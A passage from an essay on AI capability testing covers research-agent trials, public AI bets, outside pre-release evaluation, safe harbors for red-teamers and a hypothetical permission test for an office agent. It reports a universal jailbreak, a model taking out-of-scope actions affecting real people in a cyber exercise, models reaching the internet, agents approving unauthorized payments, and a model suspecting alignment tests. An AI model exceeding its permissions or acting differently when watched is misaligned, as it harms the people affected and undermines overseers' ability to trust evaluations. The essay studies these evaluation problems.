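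Twelve collaborators had recorded forecasts before seeing any results. They knew how the trial would work but not which research questions it would use.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | Median chance of 30% | No |
| Would the agents find anything that interested the original authors? | Median chance of 60% | Yes, a few minor things |
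| Would they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would they get stuck on technical errors? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| Would they cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics? | 7 of 11 said yes | No sign of it |

The forecasters underestimated the agents' engineering. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one technical fault. They were also more honest than most forecasters expected, and dropped attractive claims when their own tests did not support them.

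The two rejections are weak evidence about how often an agent would succeed. If each paper independently had a 30 percent chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49 percent of the time, and even at 50 percent, both would be rejected 25 percent of the time. We learn more from the reasons for the rejections, which were much the same for both papers.

### Who graded the agents

The graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The lead reviewers also co-wrote the CRUX report, and one member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, co-wrote the second human paper. CRUX could have reduced this problem by having outside experts grade the human papers and the agents' papers together, without telling them which was which.

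The trial also didn't compare the agents with people given the same six days. The original authors had worked for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The trial's stated aim was to measure the agents against the standard of a top conference, and it shows that they fell short. It doesn't show that they did worse than people would have under the same conditions.

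Two-thirds of the forecasters had said that a poor harness might explain a failed run. To check this, CRUX repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw was to blame, although the team had put less effort into adapting the second harness.

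In a section on their own biases, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their views about self-improving AI could have affected which questions they chose and how they interpreted the failures. Some of their co-authors blamed the failures on a lack of creativity, while others blamed poor reasoning or an early attachment to one idea. The section ends with an invitation to adversarial collaborations on follow-up studies. The team planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results are publicly known. It could not use Fable 5 in the first trial because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

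CRUX's earlier trial is a good reason not to dismiss the group as people who design tests for AI to fail. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes how they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It made two errors, forgetting where it had stored the right credentials and inventing a phone number, and only one required a person to step in. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. CRUX warned Apple a month before publishing the result, because spammers could do the same thing thousands of times.

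### A narrower test of research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published by P-Zero Research in October 2026, measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them when someone else has already chosen the problem. Its result was much more favorable than that of CRUX. Skeptics did not set this test, but it helps show how much the CRUX result depended on the question.

TasteVal has eight tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task:

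compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing time the model needs to reach it)

A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half as much computing time for its experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, including the cost of the second AI, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. It refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. Its multiplier on the other seven was almost the same.

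Opus 4.8, the model that CRUX used, had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly level with the best expert on each task. The model whose papers the CRUX reviewers rejected was therefore already very good at choosing experiments in that test.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In TasteVal, the model can get a score for each attempt and use it to decide what to try next, whereas CRUX's agents had to work out what would count as a good answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

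Fable 5.1 and CRUX's agents had some similar weaknesses. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was just luck, whereas the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. CRUX's agents drew large conclusions from small experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model label 540 of the AI systems' solutions. None of these contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human solutions. Tasks that experts can solve well with known methods can't show whether a model can invent new ones.

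TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose what to study. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that in *TASTE* by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent for guessing. "AI can do AI research" could refer to any of these skills, so a developer and a skeptic who don't specify which one could both cite good evidence.

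### A red basketball and a bell on a llama

CRUX could choose its own graders, but people who bet on AI have to agree on terms and a judge, and they can still argue afterwards.

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon draw complicated scenes correctly. DALL-E 2, one of the best image generators of the time, tended to include the right objects but mix them up. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would require something close to human-level AI.

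Alexander, the believer, wrote the test's five prompts, which included the fox, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. He would win if, by June 1, 2025, the best available model got at least three scenes right "in every particular", with ten attempts at each. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three of the pictures right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat. Vitor replied in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that he was "not conceding the bet". Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, then asked its staff to grade the pictures, and they accepted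 only the cat in a top hat. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells the rest of the story. The scores depended on the grader as well as the model:

| Date | Model | Grader | Scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
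| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader on LessWrong | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the LessWrong reader faulted only the picture of a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander also rejected an Imagen 3 fox without lipstick. Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the graders' biggest complaint about the farmer pictures in 2024 was that most of the basketballs looked orange rather than red. Gwern was willing to call the final ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

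Forecasters had expected a model to win the bet sooner. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 90 percent chance that one would win in 2023, as judged by Surge's Edwin Chen (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022), but none did. The forecasters were probably right that image models were improving quickly, but they underestimated how strict the grader would be.

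The ten attempts also made the test easier than it sounds. A model that draws a scene correctly only 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. The bet therefore tested whether a model could produce such a picture at all, not whether it could do so reliably. By June 2025 this hardly mattered, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on its first try.

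Vitor accepted the result but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, complained that Alexander had shifted the terms to get around the models' limitations and had declared victory too soon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, was not part of the bet and did not accept that it settled much. He argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that publicly known examples are a poor test of general ability because developers can train on them. This was a reasonable concern, since the prompts had been public for three years. Alexander replied that GPT-4o could handle new prompts of similar difficulty. He had also published a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, in which a fox had to hold a basketball and a newspaper and have a raven on its shoulder.

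### A mathematician concedes early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030, AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the papers had to be in number theory and meet the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in mathematics. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he needed to be more than 75 percent sure of winning to expect a profit.

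Litt was both the doubter and the judge, since a paper counted only if he thought it was good enough. That arrangement would be terrible with a stubborn doubter, but Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet that could have lasted almost five years. He had written in February that he expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Litt told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", although he expected it very soon. The concession in August was therefore a well-informed forecast, and it did not prove that AI had written an *Annals*-level paper.

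He was wrong to expect that models would take longer to acquire the missing skills, and to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. The models were doing excellent work in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics, and their vast knowledge made up for some of the human skills they lacked. Tests that treat one impressive achievement as a sign of broad ability generally have this weakness, because a model may reach that achievement differently than a person would.

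His forecast soon looked good. In September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

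### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most ambitious of the three bets is still open. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks taken from lists that Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks.

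*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a test that is close to a skeptic-chosen one, because Marcus, the doubter, wrote the items and Brundage, the believer, agreed to them. They also allowed something like a strike, leaving out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will judge the result. Its members may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Each task has to be feasible with no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may tailor a system to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A task can count even if nobody has used AI to do it, as long as the judges are convinced that AI could. This protects Brundage from losing because no company tried, but it means the judges may have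 to rule on a hypothetical.

Litt objected to the original version of the tenth task, which was to convert "arbitrary" published proofs into a form that a computer can check, because some proofs rely on so many earlier results that nobody has converted the groundwork. After he discussed this with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage softened it. The test now uses 20 papers from different areas, all of which build on material already in formal libraries or within a limited number of pages of it. The amendment left the page limit "TBA". The system must convert all 20 papers, which is still strict, because a system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass only 36 percent of the time.

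No ruling on any of the tasks is publicly known. The table gives the main evidence or the main obstacle as of December 2026.

| Task | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | YouTube lets viewers ask Gemini about a video, but the judges would need to test its accuracy on unseen films |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Depends on what the judges accept as "reliably" |
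| Write biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Depends on how many the judges check |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, but older models did not improve at a complex board game in 30 tries, as Kirgis and colleagues note |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Depends on how many the judges check |
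| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents have built far larger programs, including a C compiler and a web browser, but both had faults, according to Kapoor and colleagues |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | No accepted example, and no agreed way to measure "caliber" |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The same problem |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | The Riemann proof is a strong candidate, if the judges count mathematics and Alpöge's part was small enough |
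| Convert published proofs into checkable form | The Riemann proof shows that AI can formalize on a huge scale, but the 20-paper test is different |

To reach the pass mark, Brundage needs AI to produce a prize-caliber book, screenplay or discovery, even if it manages all seven of the other tasks. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. His stake made financial sense only if he put his chance of winning above 10/11, or about 91 percent. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

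The Riemann proof came long after those forecasts and helps Brundage a good deal, but the panel could still rule against him over the meaning of "Nobel-caliber" or "little or no human involvement". Both men would have grounds to complain about any close verdict, because they left the panel to interpret those phrases.

### Agreeing on examples as well as words

Alexander's terms looked much more precise than Litt's, yet they caused a longer argument. His standard, "correct in every particular," didn't settle whether a robot in a hat counted as a farmer. Litt's standard was a matter of taste, but everyone knew who would decide.

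A named judge helps only if both sides let the judge rule before either announces the result. Alexander and Vitor named Gwern as judge at the start, but in 2022 Alexander graded the pictures himself and published the result before Gwern ruled. Both sides should also grade a few examples together before they commit any money. Alexander and Vitor could have marked twenty of DALL-E 2's failed pictures and found out within an hour that they disagreed about what counts as red. Marcus and Brundage could still ask their panel to rank several published novels and some AI-written ones, without being told which are which, before the deadline, when $20,000 will be at stake.

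Graded standards can reveal more than a single pass mark. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of tasks its author had set for the end of 2026, gives an easier and a harder version of each. For computer games, the two AI models the author consulted judged that developers had probably already met the easier standard. They agreed that nobody had met the harder one, which requires an original game that the author considers as good as a named favorite. If the author had set only one version, the choice of version would have determined whether the result was recorded as a success or a failure.

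### How fast a correct result goes out of date

A hard test problem can be solved long before either side expects. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. A skeptic who chose the hypothesis as a test in October 2026 would have had excellent reasons to do so, but would have lost within weeks.

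A test result can be accurate for the models tested but soon become misleading about newer ones. Castelvecchi's headline in June 2026 was that humans had outperformed AI on First Proof, but by October the best system had solved nine of the ten new problems. Some of the weaknesses that *The Illusion of Thinking* reported were real in early 2025, but anyone citing them as limits of AI a year later would have needed new evidence.

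How quickly a result goes out of date depends on what it measured. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the same runs, the quality of their final solutions relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. CRUX's verdict from the summer of 2026 may already be obsolete if the skill it tested follows the first trend, but may hold for some time if it follows the second. CRUX's planned follow-up runs would be better evidence than either trend.

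People who cite a doubter's test should give the model and date along with the score. Organizers can safely reuse test items on later models only if they have kept those items secret. This rules out Alexander's prompts and CRUX's first paper, which is now published.

### Why the famous cases are not a fair sample

People tend to remember the cases in which an expert was spectacularly wrong, so the Litt and Alexander bets are weak evidence that doubters of AI usually lose. Suppose doubters set 100 tests and AI passes half of them within two years. If 40 percent of the passes become famous but only 10 percent of the failures do, the famous cases will be 20 passes and 5 failures, and AI will seem to pass 80 percent of the time.

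Settled bets are biased in the same direction. A bet that AI will do something by a certain date can end early if AI does it or if the doubter gives up, as Litt did, but a doubter who is right usually has to wait for the deadline. If Litt had still expected to win, his bet would probably have stayed open until 2030. A list of the bets settled so far will therefore tend to include too many that the believers won. A fairer count would include every bet made in a given year and wait until all the deadlines had passed.

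Publicity can favor doubters too. A list of AI models' embarrassing mistakes spreads easily, and few people check whether newer models still make them. Believers have also made bold predictions that failed and most people have forgotten. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, in 2025. A doubter who bet against that would have won, but Anthropic's models solved one of the problems less than a year later.

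## Using skeptic-chosen tests when deciding whether to release a model

AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release using tests that they mostly run themselves, and none waits for the outcome of a public bet. Outside testers gained much more access to these decisions during 2026, but skeptics still have almost no formal say in them.

### Who tests a model before release

Developers describe their pre-release tests in a model's system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It also brought in outside evaluators, including METR, which examined whether the model could automate AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days, could read its reasoning, and ran three sets of tasks. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied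 scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee.

Anthropic then judged the model against its safety framework, a written policy on which abilities call for stronger precautions. A model crosses the framework's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic concluded that neither was true. Its most important reason was that its staff had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing them.

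METR's findings were consistent with this, but METR noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. The outside test therefore supported the decision without directly testing the claim behind it. Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which METR suspected was too high.

Government bodies test some models too. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, and Anthropic included the results in the model's system card. OpenAI works with the same institute and with its American counterpart.

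Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and the code doesn't require any of the evaluators to be skeptics.

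A model can also do damage before its release, because developers use new models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps, which OpenAI then acted on.

### How much choice outside testers have

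Outside testers often choose their own test items when they measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting teams to apply their own methods to an agreed subject, such as hacking or deception. OpenAI also asked biology experts to devise their own scenarios and try them on a version of the model that answers any request. The experts scored how much the answers would help a novice. Although they had real control over the scenarios, OpenAI decided which experts took part.

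Developers keep more control over tests of safeguards. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from OpenAI, explains that when the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and the institute's experts chose how to attack. The experts found a universal jailbreak, which is a clear failure regardless of who chose the requests. If they had found nothing, readers would have learned little about requests that OpenAI had left out.

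Even testers who choose freely may reuse their tasks. METR gave Mythos 5.1 a task based on a popular public competition to train a small language model quickly. The model did very well, and METR thought it plausible that the training of Anthropic's models had been optimized for tasks like this one. METR used the task again for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Reusing it makes the models easier to compare, but by the third test the developer knows what to expect.

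| Test | Who picks the items | Who pays the testers | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' in-house tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| METR's pre-release tests of Claude models | METR | Nobody | METR signs off on a text that Anthropic may edit |
| Outside teams' tests of OpenAI's models | The team, on an agreed subject | OpenAI, unless the team declines | The team, with OpenAI's approval |
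| UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards | OpenAI | The British government | The institute |

No company is publicly known to have let an established critic choose the test items for a release decision. The nearest case is ARC-AGI-3, whose creator, François Chollet, has long argued that high scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence of general intelligence. His foundation tested GPT-6 Astra for its launch and found that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. But the test measured an ability that OpenAI wanted to advertise, and a low score would have embarrassed the company without showing that the model was unsafe to release.

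Critics could also have applied to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a program that invited safety researchers to try upcoming models and develop new evaluations. Applying did not guarantee them a role in deciding whether to release a model.

### Who pays and who may publish

METR did its pre-release tests of Claude models under unpaid agreements. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

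OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish. In the contract excerpts it has released, the contract's terms and anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and several testers have published reports after this review. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has stopped any tester from publishing something.

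Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

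Even without a veto, the developer keeps a lot of control over the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on the missing material, but readers have to trust METR about what that material showed.

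A government tester can be in a stronger position because it does not need the developer's money. In August 2026 the UK institute published a report on Claude Mythos 5, which it had given a hacking exercise with safeguards turned off and internet access enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic responded with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

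Private evaluators have a harder time staying independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

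Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and they don't show that its findings are wrong. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily.

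Skeptics aren't neutral, because finding a failure would help their reputations. This incentive makes them useful for choosing test items but unsuitable for grading the answers. An independent tester with no strong expectation might pick items that reveal little more than a random sample would. It would be sensible to have skeptics nominate the items and an independent body run the test.

### Obstacles and replies

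Some test items are too dangerous to publish. If a test asks whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the questions are a rough guide to what an attacker needs to know. Organizers can instead publish the number of items, their general subjects, the scores and a hash of each item, and let a few cleared specialists check what is withheld. They could also state, as METR does, whether any conclusion depends on redacted material.

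Running the items can be dangerous as well. The UK institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. OpenAI reports that an outside testing firm, Irregular, meant to keep its exercises offline but misconfigured the environment, so models reached the public internet. Skeptics who want to see whether an agent will break the rules need an environment where it can do so harmlessly. Many small teams can't build one, so the independent tester would have to provide it.

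Testers also depend on developers for access. Ten business days is a short time to study a new model, and the developer may change the model afterwards. METR (2026) based its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". It made them on September 23, almost seven weeks before publishing them. A developer that dislikes a tester's report can offer less access next time. One remedy is a contract that covers several releases and sets the minimum testing time, the model version and the tools. If the developer ends the contract early, the tester should be free to disclose that.

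Critics who hope a developer will hire them again may go easy on it, as the arbitrators did with brokerage firms. Paying them from a common fund would help, as would choosing the teams by lot from a list of qualified applicants. Organizers could also compare how often a model fails each team's items. If the same model starts to fail one team's items much less often than the other teams', that team has become either less skilled or less willing to write hard items, and the organizers should replace it.

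Some hostile critics will never accept that a model passed, but their test items are just as useful as other critics' because the fairness check removes bad items and someone else grades the answers. If a critic writes beforehand that a pass would not change their mind, the organizers can publish that statement with the result so that customers and regulators can decide how much weight to give the critic's later objections.

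The developer may object even more simply that it has no reason to volunteer. Its current tests satisfy its own framework, and a skeptic's test can only create trouble or delay. This is probably why no company has tried using skeptic-chosen tests. The developer would have more reason to volunteer if a large customer, an insurer or a regulator gave more credit for passing skeptics' items, as the worked example on targeting suggests they should.

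### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Skeptics learn where models fail by testing ones that are already released, often without the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this work is riskier than it should be. Companies' terms of service forbid much of what safety testing requires, such as trying to get harmful answers from a model, so researchers who do it in good faith can lose their accounts or face legal action.

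Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections: a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbor, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, they suggest either letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance or giving suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Neither protection would cover someone who used a flaw to cause harm.

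The EU code contains a version of this idea. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs without permission. This matters a great deal to skeptics, because otherwise the developer could train on their best test items once they had tried them on the model. The promise about training covers only evaluators to whom a signatory gives access, not everyone with an account.

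Many flaws affect several companies' models, since a trick that works on one model often works on others, but a researcher who discovers a flaw usually has to find the right contact at each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that accept a broad range of problems, and a center to pass each report to every developer it may concern. Existing bounties are much narrower than the proposed programs. OpenAI, for example, limits its safety bounty to a list of problems such as hijacked agents and leaks of the company's own information.

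Skeptics could use shared reports of model flaws to write items in areas where similar models have failed, and organizers could use them to check whether a nominated item was new. But the developer would read the same reports and could patch the exact examples, so skeptics should change the details of a reported flaw before nominating it.

### An illustrative protocol for an office agent

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to release an AI agent that handles email, calendars and shared files. The company claims that the agent exceeds its permissions in under 2% of ordinary tasks.

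The two sides first define the terms. The agent exceeds its permissions if it takes, or tries to take, any action that isn't on a written list of allowed actions, such as opening a colleague's private folder. A blocked attempt counts because the claim is about the agent, not the software that restrains it. Ordinary tasks are a random sample of the tasks volunteers gave an earlier version over a month. An agent that does nothing can't exceed its permissions, so the company must also show that the agent completes at least 80 percent of the ordinary tasks.

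Three teams of skeptics, one each of security researchers, privacy lawyers and office administrators, nominate 40 items each. In one of the administrators' items, an invoice is due today and the only manager who may approve it is on leave. In one of the lawyers' items, the agent has to prepare for a meeting about an employee's absences, and someone has left the employee's medical file in a shared folder.

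A neutral panel rejects 30 of the 120 items, some because the list of permissions is ambiguous and others because they involve a hacker who hides instructions in an e-mail. Such attacks are a serious danger, but they belong in a separate test of safeguards because the claim is about ordinary tasks. A computer draws 30 of the remaining 90 items, ten from each team, and the other 60 stay sealed.

An independent tester then runs these 30 items and 200 ordinary tasks in a simulated office with invented employees and no internet connection, using the settings customers will get. The tester reports a separate score for each set.

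If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through all 200 ordinary tasks without a failure is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If the agent fails none of the 200 tasks, the result therefore supports the claim. One failure raises the bound to about 2.35 percent, which is too high. But requiring a perfect score is harsh, because an agent that fails only 0.5 percent of tasks would get one just 37 percent of the time. The two sides agree to add a second stage. If the agent fails one to three of the 200 tasks, the tester runs another 300, and the claim passes if the agent fails no more than four of the 500. An agent that fails 0.5 percent of tasks now passes about 90 percent of the time, while one that fails exactly 2 percent passes only about 4 percent of the time.

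The company also commits in writing to what it will do in each case. A failure is "serious" if someone outside the company receives private information or if nobody can undo the action.

| Ordinary tasks | Nominated items | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 200 | No failures | Releases the agent and publishes both scores |
| No failures in 200 | Failures, none serious | Releases it, lists the failures next to the claim, and makes the agent ask before taking that kind of action |
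| No failures in 200 | At least one serious failure | Holds back the function involved until a new version passes sealed items and 200 fresh ordinary tasks |
| One to three failures in 200 | Any result | Delays release and runs the 300 extra tasks, then follows the rows above if the claim passes |
| Four or more in 200, or five or more in 500 | Any result | Withdraws the claim and does not release the agent with these permissions |

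Passing every ordinary task but failing some of the nominated items is the result most likely to start an argument, and it is also quite likely. Suppose the agent fails 0.5 percent of ordinary tasks and the skeptics have a targeting factor of 19, as in the example with two draws. The agent will fail about 9 percent of their items, with a 94 percent chance of failing at least one of the 30.

Suppose the agent fails three of the skeptics' tests, each time by approving a payment because the right manager was away. Without a written rule, the company could dismiss these as freak cases, and the skeptics could announce that the agent had failed on safety. Under the rule, the claim about ordinary tasks stands, but three unauthorized payments are serious if the money can't be recovered. The company would therefore release the agent without the power to approve payments.

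If the agent instead failed some ordinary tasks but none of the skeptics' items, the skeptics would have looked in the wrong places. The claim could still fail, and the organizers should recruit different skeptics for the next version. Even if the agent passed all 30 nominated items, it could plausibly fail as many as seven of the 90 items in the pool.

A failure rate of 2 percent may also be too high for customers, even if the agent passes the test. If a firm's employees give the agent 20,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 1.5 percent would mean 300 breaches of permission daily. Customers might reasonably want a limit a hundred times lower, and to establish that, the agent would have to complete about 15,000 ordinary tasks without a failure. The company should discuss the limit with customers before the test, since the skeptics can only test the claim the company makes.

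The agent may also behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment in which the research group Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those samples, compared with none of the control samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. Whoever tests the office agent should therefore read the agent's reasoning and report how often it mentions being tested.

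After release, the company should keep checking a random sample of real tasks, with customers' consent. If the agent exceeds its permissions in more than 2 percent of the sampled tasks, the company withdraws the claim, even if the agent passed every test item before release.
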